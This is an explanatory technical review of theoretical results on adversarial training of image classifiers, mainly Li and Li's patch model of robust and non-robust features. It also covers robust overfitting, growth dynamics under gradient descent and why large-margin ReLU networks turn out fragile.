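# What standard and adversarial training provably learn from robust and non-robust features

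## Adversarial training and the patch model of images

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks, especially image classifiers, harder to fool. A classifier that labels ordinary photographs almost perfectly will often mislabel one after someone changes its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. Standard training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) by gradient descent, which takes small steps that each lower a loss, a measure of how badly the network fits a set of labeled examples. Adversarial training also uses gradient descent, but at every step it first perturbs the examples to raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to fit the perturbed versions. This helps in practice, up to a point. Theorists have tried to prove what a network learns from adversarial training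 and why standard training leaves networks so easy to attack. They work with artificial data simple enough that they can follow the weights from the first step of training to the last.

### Attacks, errors and the training objective

An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to an input $x$, and the perturbation radius $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed for $\delta$, measured in a chosen norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius is 8/255, which lets the attacker shift every color value of every pixel at once by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$. An $\ell_2$ radius limits the combined size of the changes, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread thinly over all of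 them.

For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$ and a classifier $f$ that predicts the sign of its output, Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, define the clean test error as

$$\Pr\big[\operatorname{sgn} f(X) \neq y\big]$$

and the robust test error as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|X'-X\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{\operatorname{sgn} f(X') \neq y\}\Big].$$

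The maximum is 1 if the classifier misclassifies any allowed $X'$. The unperturbed $X$ is also allowed, so robust error is never lower than clean error. Robust training error averages this maximum over the training examples. Clean and robust accuracy are one minus the corresponding errors.

Adversarial training is then a minimization with a maximization inside it. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write it as

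$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\ell$ for the loss. For a deep network the inner maximum is out of reach, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random perturbation inside the radius and improves it over several steps. One $\ell_\infty$ step, with step size $s$, is

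$$\tilde\delta = \delta^{(t)} + s \cdot \operatorname{sign}\nabla_x \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}), y\big), \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \max\big(\min(\tilde\delta, \epsilon), -\epsilon\big).$$

The gradient shows which direction to change each color value to raise the loss. Taking only the sign discards the gradient's size, so every value moves by the same amount $s$. The second formula brings any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest limit. A common setting is ten steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. With this setting, a step up would take a color value from 7/255 above its original to 9/255 above, and the second formula would bring it back to 8/255. After the last step, gradient descent updates the weights on the perturbed examples, and the search for perturbations starts again with the new weights.

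### Robust overfitting

In 2020 Rice and colleagues found that continuing adversarial training too long makes robust test error worse. On CIFAR-10, at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255, the error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the size of the weight updates. By the end of training it had climbed back to 51.4%, although the robust loss on the training images was still falling. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5% at radius 4/255. They named the effect robust overfitting. It was surprising because longer standard training of large networks usually leaves test performance the same or better. Larger networks reached lower robust error, but the gap between their best and final states remained. Neither penalties on the weights nor data augmentation did better on its own than stopping early.

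Li and Li (2025) point out that on the CIFAR-10 curves, clean test accuracy stays above 80% while robust test accuracy ends near 50%. They call this combination clean generalization and robust overfitting (CGRO). In their formal definition, as the dimension of the data grows, clean test error and robust training error both go to zero, while robust test error stays above some fixed constant.

Those percentages are now out of date. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In April 2026, its top network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy at the same radius. Its training used 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks a post-processed version of the same network as the most robust, at 75.28%,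 but that score is from AutoAttack alone, and a stronger attack lowers it to 73.10%.

The best network still loses twenty points of accuracy under attack. The 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel counted at this radius do worse on average, with 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. We can't tell from test scores alone how much of this gap is due to overfitting, because that also requires the robust accuracy on the training images.

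### Inputs made of patches

To prove what a network has learned, a theorist needs data whose useful and useless parts are known in advance. Photographs do not come with such a list. Much of the theory therefore uses a patch model, in which an input $X = (x_1, \dots, x_P)$ consists of $P$ patches, each a vector of $d$ numbers, roughly like small squares cut from an image. In a simple two-class version, one patch carries the signal and the others carry nothing of use:

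$$x_p = \alpha\, y\, u \ \text{ for the signal patch}, \qquad x_p = \xi_p \ \text{ for every other patch}.$$

Here $u$ is a fixed unit vector associated with the class, $\alpha$ is the signal strength, and $\xi_p$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. The position of the signal patch can vary between inputs.

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) uses a variant of this model that allows many classes and puts a class direction plus noise in every patch. In its example, a cat's ears fill only a few patches, while most other patches hold fur texture mixed with background and look like noise to a person. There are two kinds of class direction. A robust feature $u$ is too strong for an allowed perturbation to erase. A non-robust feature $v$ also recurs throughout its class, and so helps to predict it, but is weak enough for an attacker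 to erase or replace. In one of the paper's simulations, the robust feature has strength 2, the non-robust feature has strength 1, and the $\ell_\infty$ radius is 1.2. Each feature lies along a single coordinate, so an attacker can at most reduce the robust feature to 0.8, but can push the non-robust one past zero to −0.2.

The noise matters as much as the features because a network can also use it to fit the training data. In high dimension a noise vector has squared length of about $\sigma^2 d$, while the inner product of two independent noise vectors is typically only about $\sigma^2\sqrt{d}$, which is a hundred times smaller when $d = 10{,}000$. A weight vector that points along the noise of one training example therefore responds strongly to that example and hardly at all to a new one. Fitting an example this way is memorization, which differs from learning a non-robust feature because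 $v$ appears again in new data.

### The network, and how to see what it has learned

The usual learner is a two-layer convolutional network, meaning that it applies the same weight vectors, or filters, to every patch. For class $i$, with $m$ filters $w_{i,1}, \dots, w_{i,m}$, its output is

$$F_i(X) = \sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \sigma\big(\langle w_{i,r}, x_p\rangle\big),$$

and the prediction is the class with the largest output. (From here on $\sigma(\cdot)$ with an argument is the activation, the nonlinear function that the network applies to each inner product.) The most common activation in practice is ReLU, which is $\max(z, 0)$. Theorists often replace it with a power $z^q$, or with a smoothed ReLU that behaves like a power near zero and like ReLU further out. The version in Li and Li (2024) is

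$$\sigma(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z \le 0 \\ z^q/(q\varrho^{\,q-1}) & 0 \le z \le \varrho \\ z - (1-1/q)\varrho & z \ge \varrho \end{cases}$$

with a small threshold $\varrho$ and $q = 3$ in most of the analysis.

Differentiating the output with respect to one filter $w$ gives $\sum_p \sigma'(\langle w, x_p\rangle)\, x_p$, a weighted sum of patches, so each gradient step only adds multiples of the training patches to $w$. However long training runs, the filter is its random starting value plus some multiple of $u$, of $v$ and of each training example's noise. If the features are perpendicular and of length 1, the inner product $\langle w, u\rangle$ measures the amount of $u$, and this is the standard measure in the field. A large $\langle w, u\rangle$ means that the filter has learned the robust feature, a large $\langle w, v\rangle$ that it has learned the non-robust one, and a large inner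 product with a particular example's noise that it has memorized that example. Most of the theorems are claims about which of these inner products grows. Adversarial training changes how they grow, because each update uses perturbed patches.

The power $q$ in the activation causes the network to learn only a few directions. Let $A = \langle w, u\rangle$ be the alignment of $w$ with $u$. Near the start of training, a patch $\alpha u$ increases $A$ by an amount proportional to $\alpha^q A^{q-1}$. With $q = 3$, doubling the signal strength $\alpha$ makes the increase eight times larger, and doubling the existing alignment makes it four times larger. A direction with a modest lead therefore quickly outgrows the others. Once its alignment is large, the network fits the labels and the loss is small, so updates to the other alignments shrink before those alignments have moved much from their starting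 values.

Nobody knows $u$ or $v$ for real photographs, so Li and Li (2024) instead check whether the network can classify inputs built to contain only one kind of feature.

### Why linear models were not enough

A two-layer network is a good deal harder to analyze than a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, and much of the earlier theory of adversarial training was about linear classifiers. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, study data of the form $x = y\mu + \xi$, two noisy clouds centered at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with a small share of the labels flipped. (With Gaussian noise this is a Gaussian mixture.) In this setting one can solve the attacker's problem exactly. By Hölder's inequality, the most that a perturbation of $\ell_p$ size $\epsilon$ can take away from $y\theta^\top x$ is $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$,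 where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, so the adversarial loss is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \exp\big(-y_i\theta^\top x_i + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big).$$

Gradient descent on this loss converges in direction to the classifier with the largest adversarial margin. This classifier is the unit-length $\theta$ that keeps the worst training example, after the worst perturbation, as far as possible on the correct side of the decision boundary.

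When $p = 2$, standard and adversarial training end up at the same classifier. In this case $q = 2$ as well, so for a $\theta$ of length 1 the adversarial margin on example $i$ is $y_i\theta^\top x_i - \epsilon$. The attack subtracts the same constant whatever the direction of $\theta$, so the same direction is best with or without the attack. Standard training already finds this direction because, on separable data, gradient descent with the exponential loss converges to the maximum $\ell_2$-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training point.

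The coincidence is not exact for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, since the penalty becomes $\epsilon\|\theta\|_1$, which depends on direction. But Li and Li (2024) observe that standard training in the Gaussian-mixture studies does not explicitly converge to a non-robust solution, whereas real networks are reliably easy to attack after standard training. Robust overfitting is also missing. Chen and colleagues prove that when the dimension is large enough compared with the number of examples, the centers are far enough apart and the perturbations are moderate, adversarial risk on new data comes close to the rate of flipped labels. This is the best one could hope for, and it happens even though the classifier has fit every flipped label in its training set. They note that this is very unlike the findings of Rice and colleagues. The linear model therefore seems too well behaved to explain either the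 non-robustness of standard training or robust overfitting.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, gave the first proof that adversarial training can make a ReLU network robust where standard training does not. They studied a two-layer network on data built from sparse combinations of hidden directions. Standard training reaches near-perfect clean accuracy and near-zero robust accuracy, while adversarial training reaches near-perfect robust accuracy at the same radius. They traced the standard network's lack of robustness to "dense mixtures", small components along the average of the training data that build up in each hidden weight, and proved that adversarial training removes them. They also proved that no linear classifier, and no fixed-kernel approximation of their network, can be robust on that data.

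Later results on patch data differ on what adversarial training achieves. Li and Li (2024) prove that it makes the network learn the robust features and classify almost all new inputs correctly under attack. In a paper first posted in June 2023, the same pair (Li and Li, 2025) prove that it makes the network memorize its training points, so the network stays accurate on clean data but fails on new data under attack. Both proofs concern two-layer convolutional networks.

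## Strong sparse features against weak dense features

Li and Li (2024) give the fullest theoretical argument that adversarial training teaches a network robust features. They argue that when the robust features are strong but confined to a few patches, standard training learns the weak features in the other patches and barely learns the strong ones, while adversarial training learns the strong ones. The outcome depends on which of two numbers grows faster during training, and this can be worked out by hand.

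### A few strong patches and many weak ones

The data have $k$ classes, and class $j$ has one robust direction $u_j$ and one non-robust direction $v_j$. All $2k$ directions have length 1, are perpendicular to one another and lie along coordinate axes, so each feature occupies a single coordinate of a patch. To generate an example, Li and Li draw a label $y$ at random, divide the $P$ patches into a strong set $\mathcal{J}_R$ and a weak set $\mathcal{J}_{NR}$, and fill them as follows:

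$$x_p = \begin{cases} \alpha_p u_y + \xi_p & p \in \mathcal{J}_R \\ \beta_p v_y + \xi_p & p \in \mathcal{J}_{NR} \end{cases}$$

The noise $\xi_p$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_n$ in each coordinate. Its length is about $\sigma_n\sqrt{d}$, the same order as $\beta_p$, so the noise and signal in a weak patch are similar in size. A network can still find the signal because $v_y$ lies along one coordinate, while the noise is spread over all $d$.

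Two assumptions give the model its character. One concerns strength: every $\alpha_p$ is much larger than every $\beta_p$, and the perturbation radius $\epsilon$ lies in between, well below $\alpha_p$ but at least as large as $\beta_p$. The other concerns density:

$$\sum_{p \in \mathcal{J}_{NR}} \beta_p^{\tau} \;\gg\; \sum_{p \in \mathcal{J}_R} \alpha_p^{\tau}.$$

With $\tau = 0$, the sums only count patches, and the condition means that weak patches far outnumber strong ones. Li and Li need $\tau \ge 3$, which is much more demanding because each strength is at least cubed. If a strong patch is twice as strong as a weak one, the data need more than 8 weak patches for each strong patch. If it is ten times as strong, they need more than a thousand. In the appendix, Li and Li hold $P$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ at constant order as the dimension grows, so $\gg$ can only mean a large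 constant factor, whereas in such proofs it usually means a ratio that goes to zero.

Li and Li took the patch layout and the network from *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020), a paper on why averaging several separately trained networks improves accuracy. In that model, each class has two equally strong directions, as a car has both headlights and wheels. Li and Li made the two directions unequal, so that an attacker can erase one but not the other.

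### Two ways to fit the training data

Before analyzing training, Li and Li show that a network with one filter per class can fit this data perfectly in two ways. In Proposition 3.1, the filter for class $i$ is $\gamma v_i$. As the scale $\gamma$ grows, the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class) becomes nearly zero, but an attacker can change the prediction on almost every new input. In Proposition 3.2, the filter is $\gamma u_i$. The loss again becomes nearly zero, but they claim that almost no new input can be attacked successfully.

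With the non-robust filters $\gamma v_i$, the output for the true class $y$ is about $\gamma \sum \beta_p$, summed over the weak patches, while every other class responds only to noise, at a level of about $\gamma\sigma_n$. An attacker who replaces $v_y$ with $v_{y'}$ in the weak patches therefore makes the output large for class $y'$ instead. With the robust filters $\gamma u_i$, the attacker can only reduce the signal in a strong patch from $\alpha_p$ to $\alpha_p - \epsilon$, so most of it remains.

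In this model, a classifier can be robust without losing any clean accuracy, because $u$ alone is enough to classify clean inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents an older textbook example in which the data combine one robust feature with many fragile ones, and any robust classifier has to ignore the fragile features and accept lower clean accuracy. In Li and Li's data, the robust and non-robust solutions both bring the training loss close to zero, so which one a network learns depends on the path that gradient descent takes from its random start.

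### The theorems and the explicit attack

The theorems assume that the network's number of filters per class grows as a power of $\log d$. Each weight is initialized from a Gaussian with variance $1/d$. The training set size is polynomial in $d$, as is the product of the step size $\eta$ and the number of steps.

Theorem 4.3 concerns standard training. With high probability, the trained network classifies every training example correctly and almost every new clean example too. It also classifies correctly almost all inputs from which Li and Li have deleted the robust feature, so it must have learned $v$. But the following perturbation makes it fail on almost every new example:

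$$\delta_p = \begin{cases} -\beta_p v_y + \epsilon\, v_{y'} & p \in \mathcal{J}_{NR} \\ 0 & p \in \mathcal{J}_R \end{cases}$$

The class $y'$ is chosen at random from the classes other than $y$. Since $v_y$ and $v_{y'}$ occupy different coordinates, no coordinate changes by more than $\epsilon$, so the attack stays within the $\ell_\infty$ radius. For example, it turns each weak patch of a cat into a weak patch of an elephant. Li and Li illustrate the attack on an input of nine patches, where the three strong patches stay unchanged and the other six are replaced.

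The formula does not include the network's weights, so an attacker who knows the features can write down the perturbation without seeing the network. The same perturbation fools every network that standard training produces on this data. Li and Li suggest that this may help explain transfer, the common finding that adversarial examples made for one network also fool others.

Theorem 4.4 states that adversarial training from the same kind of random start produces a network that correctly classifies all training examples under every allowed perturbation, as well as almost all inputs containing only robust features. The network's robust test error goes to zero. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites this result for robust feature learning, alongside the same pair's paper on memorization.

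### Why a small lead decides standard training

To follow the training, Li and Li approximate each filter of class $i$ as $A u_i + B v_i$, leaving out the noise and the rest of the random start. The question is then which of the two coefficients grows. Lemma 5.1 gives the change in $B$ at each step of standard training as

$$\Delta B = \frac{\eta}{k}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[(1 - \pi_i) \sum_{p \in \mathcal{J}_{NR}} \sigma'(\beta_p B)\, \beta_p \Big],$$

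where $\pi_i$ is the probability that the network currently gives to the correct class $i$. The change in $A$ has the same form, with $\alpha_p$ and the strong patches. At the start the network is guessing, so $1 - \pi_i$ is close to $1 - 1/k$ for both coefficients and favors neither.

The difference comes from the sum. As long as the activation behaves like a power, each patch contributes in proportion to the $q$th power of its strength, so

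$$\Delta A \propto A^{q-1} \sum_{p \in \mathcal{J}_R} \alpha_p^q, \qquad \Delta B \propto B^{q-1} \sum_{p \in \mathcal{J}_{NR}} \beta_p^q.$$

Of the $q$ factors of strength, $q-1$ come from the slope of the activation and one comes from the gradient step, which adds the patch to the filter. The sums of these $q$th powers appear in the density condition, which is how the assumption enters the proof. With $q = 3$, the condition implies that $B$ has the larger growth coefficient, even though each strong patch contributes more than any single weak one.

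A larger coefficient would not settle much if growth were merely exponential, since both numbers would keep growing and $A$ would only lag behind. Here the growth is faster than that. Take $q = 3$, treat time as continuous, and write $a$ and $b$ for the growth coefficients of $A$ and $B$. Then $dB/dt = bB^2$, with solution

$$B(t) = \frac{B_0}{1 - b B_0 t},$$

which reaches infinity at the finite time $t^* = 1/(bB_0)$. At that moment the other coefficient has only reached

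$$A(t^*) = \frac{A_0}{1 - aA_0/(bB_0)}.$$

If $aA_0$ is smaller than $bB_0$ by a constant factor, $A$ grows by only a constant factor while $B$ grows without bound. Both start at around $1/\sqrt{d}$, so in high dimension $A$ is still practically zero.

The version of this argument for actual gradient steps is the tensor power lemma, which Li and Li take from Allen-Zhu and Li's work on ensembles. It compares two positive sequences,

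$$x_{t+1} \ge x_t + \eta C_t x_t^{q-1}, \qquad y_{t+1} \le y_t + \eta S C_t y_t^{q-1},$$

where $C_t$ and $S$ are of constant order and $S$ is the ratio of the two growth coefficients. Suppose that $x_0$ exceeds $y_0 S^{1/(q-2)}$ by a margin that may be as small as one part in a power of $\log d$. Then by the time $x$ reaches constant size, $y$ has grown by at most logarithmic factors. The name comes from an older algorithm for extracting the components of a tensor (an array with three or more indices), whose iterations grow in a similar way, as *Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning* (2022) explains for the case of growth by the square. The lemma has become a standard tool in this kind of theory. *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (2025) uses a two-sequence version again for convolutional networks.

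The source of the lead varies between papers. In Allen-Zhu and Li's ensemble model, the two directions of a class grow at the same rate, and the random start determines which one the network learns. In their introductory example, 80% of inputs show both directions and 10% show each one alone. A single network learns one direction per class, which classifies 90% of the training examples correctly. It then memorizes the remaining 10% through their noise, and reaches 100% training accuracy but 90% test accuracy. A second network with a different random start may learn the other direction, so averaging the two networks helps. The random start matters much less in Li and Li's data. Each class has many filters, so the best-placed filter for $u$ and the best-placed filter for $v$ start at about the same level, and the density condition always gives $v$ the larger growth coefficient.

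Li and Li also show that $u$ does not catch up later in training. Once the leading filter's response to $v$ passes the threshold where the activation becomes linear, $B$ grows at a steady rate and brings the output for the true class to $\log d$ within about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps. In the polynomial region, $A$ would need on the order of $\sqrt{d}/\eta$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, to grow by even a constant factor. Growth then slows. When the output reaches $c\log d$, the factor $1 - \pi_i$ has fallen to about $1/d^c$, so each further gain of $\log d$ takes about $d$ times as long as the one before. Training for any polynomial number of steps therefore leaves $B$ at order $\log d$ and $A$ within logarithmic factors of its starting size.

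The filters do not memorize the training examples either. Each example's noise appears in only one of the $N$ terms of the average gradient, so updates to a filter's alignment with that noise are scaled by $1/N$, whereas every example of a class pushes the filter along the same $v$. By the time the filters have fitted the labels using $v$, their alignments with the noise are still around $1/\sqrt{d}$.

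### How the attack stops the weak feature

In adversarial training, the patches change at every step. Li and Li use an attack that takes a single gradient step, with a large step size $\tilde\eta$, to lower the output for the true class. It then clips every coordinate of the perturbation to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. Unlike PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient, this attack also uses its size. When the filters are barely aligned with any feature, the gradient is small, so the perturbation is small too.

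On a weak patch, the gradient of the true class's output is a sum of the filters, each weighted by the slope of its activation. Its component along $v_y$ is $\sum_s \sigma'(\beta_p B_s) B_s$, which is proportional to $\sum_s B_s^q$ over the filters $s$ of that class. The attack therefore removes $v$ from the input in proportion to how much of $v$ the network has already learned. Lemma 5.2 puts this into the growth law:

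$$\Delta B \propto B^{q-1} \sum_{p \in \mathcal{J}_{NR}} \beta_p^q \Big(1 - \min\Big\{\frac{\epsilon}{\beta_p},\ c\,\tilde\eta \sum_s B_s^q\Big\}\Big)^q,$$

where $c$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The law for $A$ is the same with $\alpha_p$ in place of $\beta_p$ and the strong patches in place of the weak ones. The minimum is the fraction of the feature that the attack takes away. It rises with the network's alignment until it hits the cap set by the radius.

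Early in training, the sums $\sum_s A_s^q$ and $\sum_s B_s^q$ are both tiny and the attack changes almost nothing, so training proceeds as before and the network learns $v$ faster. When $\sum_s B_s^q$ reaches about $1/\tilde\eta$, the fraction of $v$ that the attack removes reaches 1. The weak patches in the perturbed examples then contain no $v$, and $B$ stops growing. The cap $\epsilon/\beta_p$ on this fraction is at least 1, so it does not prevent the attack from removing all of $v$.

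For $u$ the cap is $\epsilon/\alpha_p$, which is well below 1. However strongly the network relies on $u$, the attack leaves a strength of $\alpha_p - \epsilon$ in each strong patch, so gradient descent continues to add $u$ to the filters. This time the factor $1 - \pi_i$ also stays large until $u$ has grown enough to separate the classes, because the network has little else in the perturbed examples to tell them apart. At the end of adversarial training, $A$ is of order $\log d$ and $B$ shrinks toward zero as a power of $d$. Standard training gives the reverse, with $B$ large and $A$ small.

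On this account, the network learns some of $v$ and then stops learning more from the training examples, so it never has to unlearn $v$. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports a related pattern in networks with superposition, which store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Adversarially trained models there systematically dropped their non-robust features. The paper hypothesizes that this happens because every feature an attacker can flip raises the adversarial loss, and these features also interfere more with the others. In Li and Li's model, the loss drives the network toward $u$, but a vanishing gradient limits how much of $v$ it learns.

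### The simulation worked by hand

Li and Li ran both standard and adversarial training on a small version of their data, with two classes and 100 training examples, each made up of 16 patches of 100 numbers. As before, the single strong patch had strength 2, each of the fifteen weak patches had strength 1, and the attack radius was 1.2. The network had 100 filters per class, an activation that was cubic near zero, and starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.01.

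The growth coefficient of $u$ is $1 \times 2^3 = 8$ and that of $v$ is $15 \times 1^3 = 15$. From equal starts, the continuous-time formula gives

$$\frac{A(t^*)}{A_0} = \frac{1}{1 - 8/15} = \frac{15}{7} \approx 2.1$$

at the moment when $v$ blows up. Of course $B$ does not really become infinite. The largest of 100 Gaussian starting values with this spread is typically about 0.025, and the activation turns linear once $B$ reaches 1. By then $v$ has grown fortyfold, and $u$ has gone from 0.025 to about 0.052, so stopping the clock at a realistic moment barely changes the answer.

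An unequal start would change it more. If $u$ started 1.5 times as high as $v$, it would grow fivefold before $v$ took off. For $u$ to take off first, it would have to start more than $15/8 = 1.875$ times as high, which is unlikely when each starting value is the largest of 100 draws.

We can use the same numbers to estimate roughly when $B$ will start to grow rapidly. The step size was 0.1, each class makes up half of the examples, and $1 - \pi_i$ is about one half at first, so $B$ grows by roughly $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 15 \times B^2 = 0.375B^2$ per step. Starting from 0.025, this should happen after a little more than 100 steps.

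With a step size of 1,000, and ignoring noise, the attack removes about $1000\sum_s B_s^3$ from each weak patch, which starts with a strength of 1. If one filter dominates the sum, the attack removes the whole feature once that filter's $B$ reaches 0.1, only four times its starting value. The full attack leaves a weak patch with $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$ of $v$. A filter aligned with $v$ responds negatively to this patch, and the activation is flat for negative responses, so the growth coefficient of $v$ is zero. The strong patch still has $2 - 1.2 = 0.8$ of $u$, so the growth coefficient of $u$ is $0.8^3 = 0.512$.

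| | Growth coefficient of $u$ | Growth coefficient of $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8 | 15 |
| Full attack | 0.512 | 0 |

The attack thus slows $u$ about sixteenfold and stops $v$ altogether. A slow runner wins if the other one is standing still.

In the actual run, $v$ dominated throughout standard training. In adversarial training, the network mostly learned $v$ until around epoch 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), with perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. After that, $v$ grew more slowly, and both the alignment with $u$ and the robust accuracy began to rise. The hand estimate of a little over 100 steps is of the right order, given that it ignores the noise and the gradual slowing of $v$'s growth as the attack strengthens.

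The simulation is good evidence about how the alignments grow, but weak evidence about robustness. Li and Li measured the rise in robust accuracy with PGD, which can miss successful attacks, and no classifier could do well against a perfect attacker at these settings. Two examples from opposite classes differ by at most about 2 in any coordinate, which is less than twice the radius. An attacker can therefore move either example to the input halfway between them, where any classifier must be wrong for one of the two. This holds for nearly every such pair, so true robust accuracy cannot go much above 50%. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that $\alpha$ is much larger than $\epsilon$.

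### Where the result depends on its assumptions

Li and Li assume the density condition rather than derive it, and their theorem about standard training depends on it. If the strong patch in the simulation were raised from 2 to 3, its growth coefficient would rise from 8 to 27, well above the 15 of the weak patches, and standard training alone would learn the robust feature. At 2.5, the two coefficients would be almost equal. Whether photographs satisfy the condition is an empirical question. Li and Li also ran experiments on three sets of real images (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN).

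The placement of features along coordinate axes matters because an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every coordinate by $\epsilon$. If $u$ occupies one coordinate, the attacker can reduce it by at most $\epsilon$. If $u$ is spread evenly over all $d$ coordinates, the small changes add up to a reduction of as much as $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. A feature spread out like this would have to be far stronger to count as robust, and most recognizable parts of a photograph involve many pixels. Making the features perpendicular is also a convenience, since it keeps the growth of one alignment from affecting another.

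Li and Li analyze only a two-layer network and a one-step attack, and they leave deeper networks and multi-step attacks such as PGD to future work. The choice of attack probably affects the training dynamics as well as the length of the proof. PGD's sign step moves each coordinate by a fixed amount however small the gradient is, so it could remove $v$ from the first epoch, before the network had learned any of it. The two phases seen in the simulation may therefore depend largely on an attack whose perturbations start small.

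The argument for robust accuracy also has a gap. The attack in Theorem 4.3 adds another class's weak direction to the weak patches, but the same radius lets an attacker add $\epsilon u_{y'}$, a multiple of another class's *strong* direction, to every weak patch. The network of Proposition 3.2 has filters $\gamma u_i$, and for large $\gamma$ its activation is practically linear. Its output for the true class is then at most about $\gamma\sum\alpha_p$ over the strong patches, while its output for class $y'$ is at least about $\gamma\epsilon$ times the number of weak patches. If the density condition holds and $\epsilon$ is at least as large as $\beta$, the output for class $y'$ is larger, so the attack succeeds. With the simulation's numbers, the true class would get 0.8 from one patch, and the wrong class would get 1.2 from each of sixteen patches.

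Li and Li's proof of the proposition bounds the wrong class's output by $\gamma P \epsilon$, but then drops $P$ as a constant. $P$ cannot be treated as a constant under the density condition, which requires more than $(\alpha/\beta)^3$ weak patches for each strong one. The last step in the proof of Theorem 4.4 omits the wrong class's response to an inserted $u_{y'}$. For most of the adversarial lemmas, the appendix only refers to the matching step for standard training, where this issue does not come up. The claim of near-perfect robust accuracy relies on the missing term, but the account of which coefficient grows does not.

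A different network might resist this attack. If $\alpha$ is more than twice $\epsilon$, a unit that stays at zero until its input passes a threshold between $\epsilon$ and $\alpha - \epsilon$ would respond to an attacked strong patch and ignore the inserted traces. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li say this ability to ignore small signals is the main reason ReLU networks can be robust where simpler models cannot. Li and Li's trained network does not ignore the traces, because its activation is nearly flat only very close to zero and its filters are large enough to push even a trace of size $\epsilon$ well past that region.

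*Feature Purification* also differs from the patch model on what adversarial training does to the filters. In *Feature Purification*, adversarial training only removes the dense mixtures from features that standard training has already found, so a filter should point in nearly the same direction before and after. Allen-Zhu and Li prove this for their data and report a similar pattern in two deeper networks, AlexNet and ResNet-34. In the patch model, standard training produces filters along $v$, and adversarial training produces filters along $u$, which is perpendicular to $v$. The experiments don't show which account is right, because Allen-Zhu and Li began adversarial training from the weights from standard training, whereas Li and Li begin from random weights.

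## Non-robust solutions from averaging robust features

In Li and Li's patch model, standard training produces a fragile network because weak features outgrow strong ones. Other theorists get a fragile network from data with no weak features. Each class consists of several well-separated clusters, and the center of each cluster is a robust feature. A two-layer ReLU network with one neuron per cluster could resist large attacks on this data. Gradient descent instead learns neurons that add up all the cluster centers of a class, and much smaller attacks fool the network. Inputs here are single vectors rather than lists of patches, and the perturbation radius is measured in the $\ell_2$ norm.

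### Why a large margin can mean a fragile network

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies the simplest case, in which each cluster is a single training point. The $n$ points have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular. A robust network can give each point its own neuron, with a negative bias (a constant added before the activation) that keeps the neuron at zero on every other point. If no two points have an inner product above $cd$, an attacker has to move a training point by more than $(1-c)\sqrt d/4$ to change the prediction. No network could do better than order $\sqrt d$, since the points are at most $2\sqrt d$ apart.

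To find out what training does, they use a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Suppose that the loss is logistic or exponential and has fallen far enough that the network classifies every training point correctly. The direction of the weights then converges to a KKT point (one that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum) of the problem

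$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

For a linear classifier, solving this problem puts the boundary as far as possible from the training points, but for a ReLU network it only keeps the weights small, which favors shared neurons. Suppose a class has $r$ perpendicular training points. One neuron that points along their sum can give each of them an output of 1, and it adds $\sqrt{r/d}$ to the objective. Using a separate neuron for each point adds $1/\sqrt d$ per neuron, or $r/\sqrt d$ in total, which is $\sqrt r$ times as much. But the shared neuron responds to all $r$ directions, so an attacker can push a little along every one of them.

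Vardi and colleagues prove that every KKT point is fragile in this way, whatever the width of the network. When each class holds a fixed share of the points, an attacker can change the prediction on every training point with a single vector, by subtracting it from the positive points and adding it to the negative ones. The vector points along $\sum_i y_i x_i$ and has length of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. If the inner products stay bounded and $n$ is proportional to $d$, its length stays constant while the norms of the inputs grow as $\sqrt d$. The theorem covers only attacks on training points and assumes fewer training points than dimensions.

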